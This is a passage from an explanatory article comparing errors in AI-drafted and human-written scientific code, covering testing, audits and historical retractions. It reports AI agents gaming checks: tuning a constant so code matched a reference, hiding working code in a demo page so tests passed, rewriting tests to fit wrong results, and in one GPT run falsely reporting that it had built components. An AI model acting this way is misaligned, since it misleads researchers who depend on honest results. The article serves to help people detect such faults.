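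To check the tests themselves, Barnes recommends breaking the code on purpose, such as by changing a "less than" to a "greater than", and confirming that at least one test fails. He calls these falsification tests, and software engineers call the technique mutation testing. It exposes tests that cannot fail, but it would not have exposed α. Setting α to 0 pushed errors over the limit, so the tests would have passed this check.

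The reference needs checking too if an agent prepared it. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent that had to read experimental measurements off a published figure. It ignored some points and made up others, without expressing any doubt. Code adjusted to match that data would be fitted partly to invented measurements.

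### Logs, and when to step in

A log doesn't prevent wasted work unless someone checks it for signs that progress has stalled. In the CLAX-PT project, the log stopped later sessions from reopening solved problems such as the grid spacing, but it did not end the 33 futile sessions, because each tried something new and recorded it properly. Nguyen now suggests that a person should review the work after five to ten sessions without steady improvement, and estimates that this would have moved the review from session 56 to about session 30.

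In the Aether.jl project, Ho tried to settle such questions earlier. Each module began with a session in which the agent wrote no code, but discussed the design with Ho and recorded the options they rejected. A separate session did the programming, and the agent had to stop and ask before departing from the design. This approach might have made the choice between the two branches of CLASS-PT explicit at the start, though nobody has compared the two ways of working.

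Ho's logs are also harder to skip, because the version-control system rejects any code change that lacks a log entry, which has to name the model and quote the prompts and every human correction. In 38 of 60 sessions, a correction led to a new rule or an updated design document. One such rule stopped agents from repeatedly putting slow input checks inside the main time-stepping loop.

Barnes would go further and publish the prompts with a timed record of every change to every file, whoever made it. The times matter because an agent can alter an early step of an analysis after the researcher has checked a later one, which leaves the later result out of date. Records can also help establish what a project cost. Nguyen could not work this out because someone had deleted the session transcripts before the audit. Barnes cautions that such records show how closely researchers monitored the AI,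 not whether the result is accurate.

### Delivering what the tests check

In CLAX-PT, a tuned formula could pass the tests as well as a correct one. An agent can also pass valid tests without building what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave two agents a working data table for web pages and asked for the same table as a reusable library in a different framework. One agent used Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The researchers had 222 tests of the table's behaviour. In some runs the agents could use these tests while working, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed, not how it worked.

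Tests of this kind need a small demonstration page that uses the library. Several agents put the working code directly in that page, so the tests passed whether or not the library worked. The researchers examined four parts of each library, such as sorting and selecting rows, and checked whether the page used them:

| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed (of 222) | Runs with an unused or missing part |
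|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148–189 | 0 |
| Available but never run | 1 | 161 | 0 |
| Used, with a warning that they were not the goal | 5 | 221–222 | 2 |
| Used, with looser instructions | 6 | 221–222 | 5 |

One GPT run passed 221 tests with a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, and reported that it had built the components. The warning seemed to help Claude, whose three runs with it were sound, but both GPT runs that used the tests had three unused parts. The looser instructions differed in several ways, so the warning may not be the only cause.

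Ma and colleagues confirmed that a part was unused by replacing its code with code that does nothing and rerunning the tests. In one GPT library, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. In a Claude library that the page did use, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. A researcher can do the same with a simulation by making the solver return zeros and rerunning the tests. If they still pass, they are not testing the solver.

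The study covers 18 runs by two agents on one task, building a web component, which is very different from writing a simulation. Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is. Hiding the tests would not be a good remedy, because the agents that worked without them built real libraries that missed between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours.

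## Errors in scientific code written by people

Missing terms and tuned numbers count against AI assistants only if people make such mistakes less often. O'Brien cites some estimates that around half of the scientists who program have had no formal training in it. O'Brien and colleagues point to coding errors that forced retractions in healthcare and public policy. The most thorough measurements of how far human-written programs go wrong date from the 1990s and cover professional software.

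### Nine programs, one set of data

Companies that search for oil and gas under the sea send sound into the rock and record the echoes. The recordings contain at least as much noise as signal, so software processes them in about 30 mathematical steps before a geologist sees the result. In the early 1990s, rival companies each had their own software for this and kept it secret, although many of the steps followed the same published mathematics. Scientists rarely have so many independent programs for one job, because they tend to share code.

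Hatton and Roberts (1994), in *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?*, compared such packages on identical data. Hatton (1997), in *The T-Experiments*, describes the design. Nine packages took part, each with about 750,000 lines, of which the test used perhaps 150,000. A 46-page document fixed the order of the steps and every setting. The researchers compared the outputs after each of 14 steps that used published algorithms:

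| Point of comparison | Spread between packages |
|---|---|
| After reading the data from tape | 0.001% |
| Fourth | about 8% |
| Sixth to tenth | about 30–100% |
| After a step that compresses the data | about 20% |
| Final output for the geologist | about 100% |

The packages' results agreed to six significant figures at the start but only one or two at the end. Geologists need about three to position a well, and the nine final pictures suggested different rock structures. Hatton warns that such a difference could put a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place.

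Rounding cannot explain a spread this large, because a single package gave results that matched to four figures on different computers. Some packages had also shifted the data by one or two time samples, a common result of starting an array index in the wrong place. Hatton and Roberts removed these shifts before they calculated the spread, so the table understates the disagreement. In several cases they reported a discrepancy to the package's developers, who found a fault each time. Correcting the fault made the discrepancy disappear.

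For less precisely defined steps, where the companies used their own versions, results differed two to seven times as much as they did for the published algorithms. Hatton attributes the extra variation to differences in specification.

Nobody knows what the rock really looked like, so the experiment cannot show which package was closest to the truth. Hatton adds in a later paper, *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, that the packages' results moved closer together with each repair, but that no one could say what they were converging to. The experiment covers one industry, though its quality standards were better than average and every company that took part had a written testing policy.

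### Independent programmers, shared mistakes

Comparing the seismic packages exposed faults because the companies had made different mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson measured how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs.

Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The program had to examine simulated radar echoes, test 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared every output with that of a heavily tested reference program.

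The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. If their failures were independent, the individual failure rates p₁ to p₂₇ would determine how often at least two programs fail on the same input:

P(none fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fail) − P(exactly one fails)

If the programs failed independently, the million inputs would produce about 127 shared failures, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

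The effect is starker in single pairs of programs. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed on 936, including all 323 of the Virginia program's failures. Chance alone would give less than one shared failure.

Some of the shared mistakes were mathematical. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes near 0 degrees. The cosine of 0.1 degrees is 0.9999985, so a comparison that keeps only a few digits can't tell that angle from 0. Another part of the program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer checked for only one of these angles.

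About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. Another possibility is that compilers and testing remove the mistakes that only one person makes and leave the shared ones. They do not attribute the shared faults to the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

The 200 acceptance tests missed even simple mistakes. In one program, a function call used y[i] instead of y[j], and the program failed on 1,297 of the million inputs. A program that fails this rarely has about a 77 percent chance of passing 200 random tests.

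The experiment used one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs. They defend their use of students by pointing out that the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in others. The Shape of Code notes that later experiments with people had much lower error rates, which suggests that using students made the failures more common, though other teams also found shared faults. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus found them in programs written by AI agents too (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026).

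When someone writes a second program to check another person's, a disagreement larger than the expected numerical error is good evidence that something is wrong. Agreement is good evidence against slips such as a wrong index, which two people are unlikely to make in the same place. It is much weaker evidence that the difficult parts of the problem are right, because both people may have misunderstood the same thing.

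The launch program in Knight and Leveson's experiment gave yes-or-no answers, so two programs that get the same condition wrong will match. A simulation outputs numbers with many digits, and two unrelated mistakes will almost never produce the same ones, but two people who copy the same wrong formula can still get matching results. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for failures that could affect every copy and change the designs to avoid them, rather than relying on separate teams to produce different designs by chance. A similar approach for a simulation would be to base the second program on a different numerical method and a different textbook.

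### Five retractions from a swapped pair

Geoffrey Chang, a biologist at the Scripps Research Institute in California, published five papers between 2001 and 2005 on the structures of two cell membrane proteins. All five were wrong because of an error in a small program his group used to prepare its data.

To find a protein's structure, researchers shine X-rays through a crystal of it and work out the positions of the atoms from the scattered beams. The beams come in pairs that differ slightly in strength, and the sign of that difference distinguishes the structure from its mirror image. The program swapped the two members of each pair when it converted the measurements, which reversed the sign.

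Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, investigated why nobody noticed. He took two correct data sets from other proteins, deliberately reversed the sign and ran the usual software. The statistics researchers use to judge their progress hardly changed, and the resulting map of the protein was just as clear but mirrored. In a detailed map the mistake is hard to miss, because the protein's spiral parts turn the wrong way, but at the resolution of Chang's first paper it is very difficult to see which way they turn.

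Chang's group fitted a normal protein into the mirrored map, which put essentially every atom in the wrong place. One warning was a high free R factor, a measure of how badly a model predicts data held back from the fitting. The group attributed it to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the protein at once, which lowered the free R factor by 7 percentage points. Much like a fitted correction, the extra copies reduced the mismatch without fixing its cause. Jeffrey thinks the group cared more about getting the statistic into a publishable range than about how well the model fitted the map.

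In September 2006, another laboratory published a structure that contradicted Chang's. Pincock's *Swiss Structures* credits it to Kaspar Locher's group. Chang then traced the mistake to about ten lines of code, according to Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio*. He said he had not questioned the program's output at the time.

Other laboratories had contradictory evidence years earlier. The Third Bit's *Sign Error => Five Papers Retracted* (2007) quotes the biochemist Gregory Petsko, who wrote that some scientists could not publish results that seemed to conflict with Chang's structures, and that one had a grant application rejected for the same reason. People trusted the published structures, so the conflicting measurements seemed wrong.

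### A script that depended on the computer

Chemists often identify a molecule by comparing its measured chemical shifts with calculated ones. Chemical shifts are signals from atoms in a magnetic field that depend on each atom's surroundings. In 2014 Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye published Python scripts to help with the calculation.

The scripts collected their input files with Python's glob module, which returns files in whatever order the operating system supplies, as Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* explains. A simplified example shows how the order can matter. Suppose a molecule switches among three shapes, and a script has to average their shifts, weighted by how common each shape is. If it reads the weights from one list of files and the shifts from another, the two lists must be in the same order:

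| Shape | Shift | Correct weight | Weight after a sorting mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | 70% | 20% |
| B | 7.4 | 20% | 70% |
| C | 7.8 | 10% | 10% |
| Average | | 7.16 | 7.36 |

Both averages are believable. According to ChemistryViews, the real scripts gave correct results on Windows 10 but not on Ubuntu 16 (a Linux system) or on one of two macOS versions.

Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors* reports that Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, found the problem in 2019 while verifying a professor's results on compounds from cyanobacteria. His group's corrected scripts sort the files themselves and warn the user about possible problems. Other papers had cited the 2014 work more than 150 times, though Chemistry World cautions that probably not all of them used the code. Papers seldom name the operating system, so readers usually can't tell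 which results to distrust. A test suite would have caught the mistake only if someone had run it on an affected system.

### Mistakes in the reference answers

People also make mistakes in the answers used to check code. SciCode is a set of research programming problems, with solutions and tests, that scientists prepared to measure how well AI models write scientific code. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) reports an audit that examined the test problems one at a time and then put them through a second, adversarial review. It found 262 defects, and only one of the 64 problems had none.

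Of these defects, 192 made the tests too strict or wrong, which could cause a correct solution to fail. Only eight made the tests too lenient. Finding 177 of the 262 required knowledge of the physics or mathematics, so a programmer without that background would probably have missed them. The total includes flaws in the wording, so it is not a count of coding errors alone. These results are still consistent with the reversed signs that Song and colleagues found in expert-written MOOSE inputs.

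### What kinds of faults people leave in code

Alongside the seismic experiment, Hatton analysed 55 Fortran packages and 68 C packages in regular use across some 40 fields, more than five million lines of code. His tools checked the code, without running it, for misuse of the language, such as reading a variable before it has been given a value. One in seven calls between routines in Fortran, and one in 37 in C, was inconsistent with the routine being called. He counted about 12 serious faults per 1,000 executable lines of Fortran. For C, the paper's conclusion gives about 8, but one of its tables implies about 5. He judged one nuclear engineering program so bad that he compared it to a random number generator.

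These faults are likely to cause trouble eventually, but Hatton did not show that each had produced a wrong result. The tools also can't detect wrong physics, such as the missing k′u′ term in the heated-rod program.

More recent studies classify bugs that someone noticed and reported. An earlier study by Franco and colleagues collected 269 numerical bugs from six libraries, including NumPy, SciPy and LAPACK, as the survey *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025) notes. Rathnasuriya, Majoju and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation on Numerical Bugs in GPU Programs Towards Automated Bug Detection*, began with the categories from that study and changed them to suit graphics processors. They sorted 397 bugs reported on the code-sharing site GitHub between January 2020 and June 2024:

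| Category | Share | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Data types and operators | about 60% | The library doesn't support a type of number or an operation |
| Precision | 24% | Rounding, converting between number formats, or values too large or too small to store |
| Special values | 12% | Infinity or "not a number" spreads through a calculation without a warning |
| Device | 4% | Different generations of processor support different levels of precision |

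About 46 percent of the bugs produced an error message, 45 percent produced a wrong result, and the rest made the program slow. The researchers searched for words such as "overflow" and "precision" and kept only numerical bugs with a documented fix. The percentages therefore don't measure how often people choose the wrong equation or boundary condition.

*The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) looks for signs of "scientific debt", places where code falls short of the science it is meant to represent. Problems with computational accuracy make up about 31 percent of these signs in Astropy, a library for astronomers, and 30 percent in GROMACS, which simulates molecules. In MOOSE, about 31 percent concern the translation of theory into code. These are shares of each project's total, so they can't show which project has the most mistakes.

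Faults also occur outside the numerical core. *Understanding Bugs in Quantum Simulators* (2026), a study of 394 confirmed bugs in 12 programs, notes that earlier studies of software such as compilers found most failures in the layers that connect and coordinate the parts. The program that misled Chang's group belonged to such a layer, since it only converted data from one form to another.

### How the errors came to light

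People found most of these errors when they had an independent result to compare. Locher's group had its own crystal structure, Luo ran the scripts on a different system, and Hatton and Roberts had nine packages to compare. Rathnasuriya and colleagues note that developers can always compare code for graphics processors with a version for an ordinary processor. In one of their examples, a sum came to 799.969 on an ordinary processor and 794.618 on a graphics processor.

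A surprising conclusion can prompt a second look. The biologist Barry Hall published a paper claiming that the usual measures of confidence in evolutionary trees don't reflect how accurate the trees are. A colleague noticed a discrepancy, and Hall traced it to a software bug and asked the journal to retract the paper. "The conclusion that we came to was completely wrong," he told Flores, who reported the retraction in *PLoS journal retracts phylogenetics paper*. The colleague would have had less reason to look if the bug had produced the expected answer, so known cases probably overrepresent errors with surprising results. Nobody can count the errors that confirmed what researchers already believed.

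Some faults stay hidden because they rarely have any effect. Hatton cites Adams's study of IBM products, in which about a third of the faults each took more than 5,000 years of running time, added up over all users, to cause a first failure. Ordinary testing has little chance of finding such a fault. Some faults in the seismic packages had also been there through many years of use before anyone compared the packages.

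Many people now report problems on the public page where a paper's code is stored. *ReproRepo* (2026) collects such reports for conference papers and separates crashes from two kinds of silent error, in which either the released setup doesn't match the paper or the code finishes but its numbers disagree with the published ones. A user can report a crash after a single attempt, but has to compare the output with the paper to notice a silent error.

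## How AI-drafted errors differ from people's

The clearest way to find out whether AI assistants and people make different mistakes is to give both the same task and check the results the same way. Several studies have done this with contest problems and general software, but they mostly counted security flaws and untidy code. Those counts can miss scientific errors, such as a program computing the wrong temperature.

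### The same task for people and AI

*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compares C++ solutions to 851 programming contest problems. People wrote 1,695 of the programs, and three freely downloadable models (Gemma 3, LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder) wrote 7,223. The researchers looked for faults with several kinds of tool. Static analysers, such as cppcheck and clang-tidy, examine code without running it. Sanitizers check a program as it runs and report forbidden operations, such as writing past the end of an array. The model checker ESBMC searches for any input that would cause a forbidden operation.

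| Tool | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| cppcheck | 38% | 45% | 0.68 |
| clang-tidy | 30% | 59% | Not reported |
| Sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% | 2.15 |
| ESBMC | 57% | 60% | 0.75 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that a tool was more likely to flag AI code than human code, after adjustment for factors such as problem difficulty. The tools give conflicting results on whether AI or human code is safer. The sanitizers' results deserve the most weight because they show what a program did while it ran. ESBMC gave a conclusive result for only 40 percent of the programs, and it also tries inputs that the contest rules out. The sanitizers flagged 657 programs and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but only 120 programs were on both lists.

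The comparison also favored the human programs because the researchers chose solutions that the contest had already accepted, while each AI program was a first attempt that the model could not run. Three-quarters of the human programs passed all the available tests, compared with 19 percent of the AI programs. The odds ratio for the sanitizers allows for this difference. Among programs that passed every test, the sanitizers flagged 14 of 764 AI programs and 27 of 748 human ones, but these AI programs are probably not typical because so few passed.

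For a simulation, the most relevant of these faults is integer overflow, in which a whole number grows too large for the variable storing it. Overflow was about eight times as common in the AI programs as in the human ones. One Gemma program counted its steps with an ordinary integer, which overflowed after about two billion steps. ESBMC missed the overflow because it checked only the first ten repetitions of each loop. Reading outside an array was more common in human programs (1.2 percent, compared with 0.8 percent of AI programs).

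Larger studies rely on static analysis alone. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, took 507,044 functions that people had written for open-source projects. They gave three models each function's description and first line, and asked for a new version. They then counted the functions with at least one warning:

| Author | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 34% |
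| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 39% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 27% |

Qwen had the highest rate in Python and the lowest in Java, so the study doesn't support a general ranking of people and AI. Many of the warnings are also about style. Nearly half of the warnings for human Python code came from one rule that programmers often break on purpose, which forbids using variables meant for internal use.

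The most common warning for all three models' Python code was about unused function arguments. These are often harmless, but they can be serious in a simulation. For example, a function that doesn't use its diffusivity argument gives the same answer for copper and aluminium.

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo added C to their earlier study, bringing the total to 787,562 functions. They also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks that had caused trouble for the older models. Its code had 933 defect warnings and the human code had 947. But security warnings appeared in 30.2 percent of Claude's functions and 22.7 percent of the human ones. They say they did not measure whether any of the code was correct.

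Evidence from working projects comes closer to measuring correctness. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) counted how many of the changes accepted by popular open-source projects needed a fix within 30 days. It found that 3.68 percent of changes by AI agents did, compared with 2.34 percent of changes by people. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a margin of error from 1.10 to 2.39.

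None of these studies asked people and AI to write the same simulation. The nearest comparison comes from Idaho National Laboratory, where researchers used AI agents to add test cases to a program that simulates tritium, a fusion fuel. According to *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, a case that had taken an experienced contributor four to five days took about six hours with an agent. That comparison was informal and did not cover mistakes.

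*scicode-lint* (2026) cites Soergel's estimate that a medium-sized bioinformatics analysis written by people almost certainly contains at least one error that changes its output. This is an estimate rather than a count of errors, and there is no equivalent for AI-written code. The remaining option is to check whether people also show each behaviour that supposedly sets AI errors apart.

### Tidy code that hides mistakes

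Readers learn to distrust code that looks careless, but they lose that warning sign if an AI assistant writes neat code even when it gets the physics wrong.

Mahmud and colleagues' results fit this idea. Tools that only read the code flagged the AI programs less often, while tools that analyzed the programs as they ran flagged them more often. Improta and colleagues found that the three older models wrote functions about half as long as people's, with half as many branches. They also found that in human Python code, functions with less predictable structure had slightly more defects (a correlation of 0.06 after allowing for length). In DeepSeek's Python, the more predictable functions had more defects (a correlation of 0.18 in the other direction), because its boilerplate carried recurring faults. A reader who checks familiar-looking code less carefully could therefore miss defects, although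 both effects are small.

The style of AI-written code is changing. Older models wrote unusually short code, but Claude Opus 4.8's Python functions were 98.7 percent as long as the human ones. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) found more branching in code by several GPT models than in human solutions. Improta and colleagues found that, after allowing for length, complexity did little to predict the number of defects, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

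Human-written code can also look correct and be wrong. One of Knight and Leveson's student programs had y[i] and y[j] mixed up but still passed 200 tests. None of these studies showed readers the same mistake in both neat and messy code, so there is no direct evidence that neatness makes people miss mistakes, or that it does so more often when AI wrote the code.

### Misread requests and slips

A slip is a mistake, such as a wrong index, made by an author who knows what the code should do. Misreading a request leads to code that consistently does the wrong thing. Many of the wrong boundary conditions in MooseBench appear to come from misread requests.

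*Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) suggests that misreadings matter more as models improve. In its tests on solvers for quantum problems, weaker models often failed to write code that ran or used libraries incorrectly, while stronger models mainly had difficulty getting the science right. Letting a model run and revise its code helped mostly in the first five rounds, and mainly with problems such as syntax. Slips plausibly become rarer in finished code because many of them cause a crash, which an agent can see and fix.

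AI-written code still contains slips. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, analysed 86,726 AI-written programs that did not compile or failed while running, and noted that generated code often omits basic input checks. They collected only failures, so their total cannot be used to estimate how common slips are. Older studies disagree on how AI errors compare with human ones. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one study in which AI code shared common mistakes with human code, and another that identified ten bug patterns that differ from human ones.

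People misread specifications too. Seismic packages disagreed more on loosely defined steps, which Hatton attributed to differences in specification. Researchers who write their own simulations can be wrong about the physics, but they have no request to misread because the specification is in their heads. A student who codes from a supervisor's two-line email runs much the same risk of misreading as an AI assistant, so some of the apparent difference between AI and human errors may come from delegation.

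One mistake in the Idaho project shows how hard it can be to assign blame. The agent was reproducing a published model of tritium escaping from a ceramic that neutrons had damaged. As the ceramic heats up, the damage heals and releases trapped tritium. The agent left out the term for this release, as the source paper had, so the program overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped. A reviewer on the project noticed the omission, and a careful physicist might have too, but a person who copied the equations faithfully would have made the same mistake.

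### Errors shared by code and tests

Hamdi and colleagues counted the shared errors in agents' work, but nobody has published a comparable count for people who test their own programs. Knight and Leveson showed that programmers working separately can share misconceptions, and someone who writes both a program and its tests could easily repeat a misconception in both.

AI assistants have an advantage over people in testing their own code, because a researcher can open a new conversation and ask for tests without showing the code, while a person can't forget a program they wrote. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written without seeing the code caught more faults than tests written with it.

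The disadvantage is that one model's habitual misreading of an equation could turn up in unrelated projects, because many laboratories use the same few models. Two researchers who misunderstand an equation may do so in different ways. Switching models does not always help, as the furnace equation showed.

Human reviewers may still notice different problems than AI reviewers do. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that AI coding agents find in software with those that its maintainers fix. The agents more often found local faults, such as wrong arithmetic or a wrong comparison, while the maintainers more often fixed code that did not handle its inputs completely. The difference may partly reflect what maintainers choose to fix, but it is a reason to have a person review code that an AI reviewer has already passed.

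### Outputs adjusted to pass

AI agents have tuned code until it matched a reference, as with α = 0.27 in CLAX-PT, and have rewritten tests to fit a wrong result.

People do similar things, as Chang's group did with its 16 copies of the protein, and as developers do when they store new expected outputs without checking them. Nobody has counted how often people or agents do this, so their rates can't be compared. But an agent can try many values for a number in one session, which makes it easier to find one that works by chance.

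Tuning is also a normal part of science, so it is sometimes hard to recognise as a fault. In the Idaho project, the agent helped fit the tritium model's parameters to measurements, which reduced the typical error from 23.1 to 9.2 percent. Each parameter in such a fit has a physical meaning, and the measurements are used to determine its value. But if the researchers had run the same fit before anyone noticed the missing term, the parameters might have shifted to make up for it. The result would have looked like a success, whether a person or an agent had done the fitting.

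### Nobody remembers the reasoning

A colleague who wrote a program last month can usually explain why it uses a particular boundary condition, but if an AI agent wrote it, there may be nobody to ask. Chacón Sartori (2025) argues in *Architectures of Error* that people can often reconstruct how they solved a problem and identify the assumption that misled them, but that nobody can trace the calculation inside a language model that led to a faulty line.

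However, human memory is a low standard for comparison. Faults remained in the seismic packages through years of use, and people leave laboratories. An agent's session can leave a full written record, which few human programmers produce. The Idaho team stored these raw logs alongside the code. It also had the AI write readable summaries, but found that they shortened or obscured the account of how the agent made its decisions. The raw log is therefore worth keeping, though it records only what the agent wrote and did, which may not be everything that shaped the result.

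Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that when an agent's change was faulty and later repaired, the same agent made the repair 69.6 percent of the time. Earlier studies that they cite found that individual developers fix roughly half of their own bugs. "The same agent" here means the same product, such as Codex or Copilot, and a new session normally starts without the old one's reasoning, so the higher figure does not show that agents remember their work better. It does show that code can be repaired when its original author is missing. The risk of a fault going unrepaired is greater when a scientific program gives no sign of it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite a study in which developers felt less ownership of code as agents worked more independently, and someone who feels less responsible for a program may be less likely to question it.

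### Does the cause of an error matter?

Chacón Sartori argues that human and AI errors have different causes even when they look alike, so they call for different checks. He defines an "architecture of error" as the mechanisms that cause an author's typical failures. In people, these are limits on memory, attention and reasoning, while a language model's failures come from predicting likely text based on its training data. He points out that if someone accidentally replaced every C++ print command in that data with Python's, the model would learn to write faulty C++ every time.

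He applies the distinction to four areas:

| Area | Typical cause in people | Typical cause in AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the code | A misunderstanding or lapse of attention | Code that is plausible but does not fit together |
| Security | Oversight, pressure or malice | Copying insecure patterns from training data |
| Limits of knowledge | Forgetting, or a faulty picture of a large system | Too little room for the whole project in the model's context |
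| Control | Habits, fatigue and learning | Random variation between runs of the same request |

The causes can also combine. If a project is too long for a model to process at once, the model may write a function that makes sense by itself but contradicts a convention set elsewhere in the project. Chacón Sartori concludes that checking AI code should include repeated runs, tests of both the whole system and its parts, and a record of the prompts and model versions.

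Chacón Sartori's argument is about mechanisms, and he does not measure how often each kind of error occurs. His main example is a long request for a program that assigns tasks to many workers at once. He reports that leading models of 2025 failed it, but also says it would challenge expert programmers, and he did not test any on it.

Some of his claims are now dated. He writes that a model cannot recognise its own failures unless a person has defined what counts as one. Agents have since found and repaired many of their own mistakes, including most of the logged issues in CLAX-PT, but they did this by comparing their output with a reference program that a person had chosen, so his claim still partly holds. He expects particular errors to change as models do, but argues that the four areas will remain a useful way to sort them.

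The main reply to his argument is that a check tests the code, whoever wrote it. If the heated-rod program lacks the k′u′ term, a test against a manufactured solution produces the same wrong temperatures whether a student or Claude left it out. The Idaho team makes this argument for problems with known answers.

Who or what wrote a program doesn't change what a check can detect, but it matters when deciding which checks to run if time is short and how to interpret a pass. Agreement between two programs is better evidence if their authors tend to make different mistakes. A reader who skims routine-looking lines is assuming that the author is unlikely to have made mistakes there. For a simulation that an AI drafted from a request in words, the MooseBench results are a good reason to check the boundary conditions first. Nobody has run MooseBench on people, so it is not known whether checks of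 a colleague's program should start elsewhere.

### What else could explain the differences

MooseBench is typical in having no human control group. A control group is hard to arrange for scientific code because specialists would have to spend hours or days on problems they don't need solved. Without one, a high AI error rate may partly reflect how hard or vague the tasks are.

In studies that compare AI code with human code, the human programmers often had different information from the models. Cotroneo and colleagues gave the models a short description and the first line of each function, while the original programmers knew the whole project, including why a function needed each argument. The models' unused arguments may therefore be as much a result of the missing context as of the models themselves. If the human code is public, the models may also have seen it during training. Improta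 and colleagues think this would make AI code look more like human code and shrink the measured differences.

Reviewers complicate studies of working projects because they often know or can guess who wrote a change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 25 percent of reviewed changes by people had only human reviewers, compared with 8 percent of those by agents. Less human attention before acceptance could let through more faults that need fixing later, which might explain some of the higher repair rate. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review on AI code. The extra rounds could reflect worse code or more suspicious reviewers, and extra scrutiny also turns up faults that would have gone unnoticed in a colleague's work.

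Models change faster than researchers can publish studies of them. The ChatGPT code in Cotroneo and colleagues' study dates from April 2023, and the agent-written changes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed date from mid-2025 or earlier. Models also differ from one another. In Hamdi and colleagues' finite element tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs more than twice as often as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure for "AI code". AI-written functions were unusually short in 2025, but Claude Opus 4.8's were not. The excess of security warnings had shrunk in some languages and remained in others.

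### Which check exposes which error

Most documented kinds of error occur in both AI-drafted and human-written code. A dash in this table means the studies give no clear example, but the error may still occur.

| Error | Check that exposes it | Example in AI-drafted code | Example in human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a different problem | Compare equations, coefficients and boundaries with a written specification | Wrong boundary conditions in MooseBench | Seismic packages that interpreted loosely defined steps differently |
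| Missing term | Manufactured solution in which every term matters | Density missing from the furnace equation | — (the tritium paper omitted a term, but in its equations) |
| Wrong sign or factor | Exact solution or reference program | Stray h³ in CLAX-PT | Reversed sign in the program used by Chang's group |
| Wrong index or array order | Stage-by-stage comparison, with data that are not symmetric | Matrix with the wrong array order in CLAX-PT | Seismic data shifted by one or two samples |
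| Overflow or lost precision | Sanitizers, long runs and extreme inputs | Step counter in a Gemma program | Comparing cosines of very small angles |
| Result that depends on the computer | Run on a second operating system | — | Chemical shift scripts that relied on file order |
| Calculation never done | Direct comparison of outputs, or replacing the solver with zeros | Translated programs that filled their output with zeros | — |
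| Shared error in code and test | A reference result from an independent source | Kimi K3's misread material parameter | — (separate programmers made the same mistakes) |
| Fitted correction | Settings far from those used for tuning, and a derivation of the number | α = 0.27 in CLAX-PT | Sixteen copies of a protein fitted to a mirrored map |
| Test changed to fit the output | Tests that the code's author cannot edit | 30 of 249 wrong runs in Hamdi and colleagues' tasks | New expected outputs stored without proper checks |
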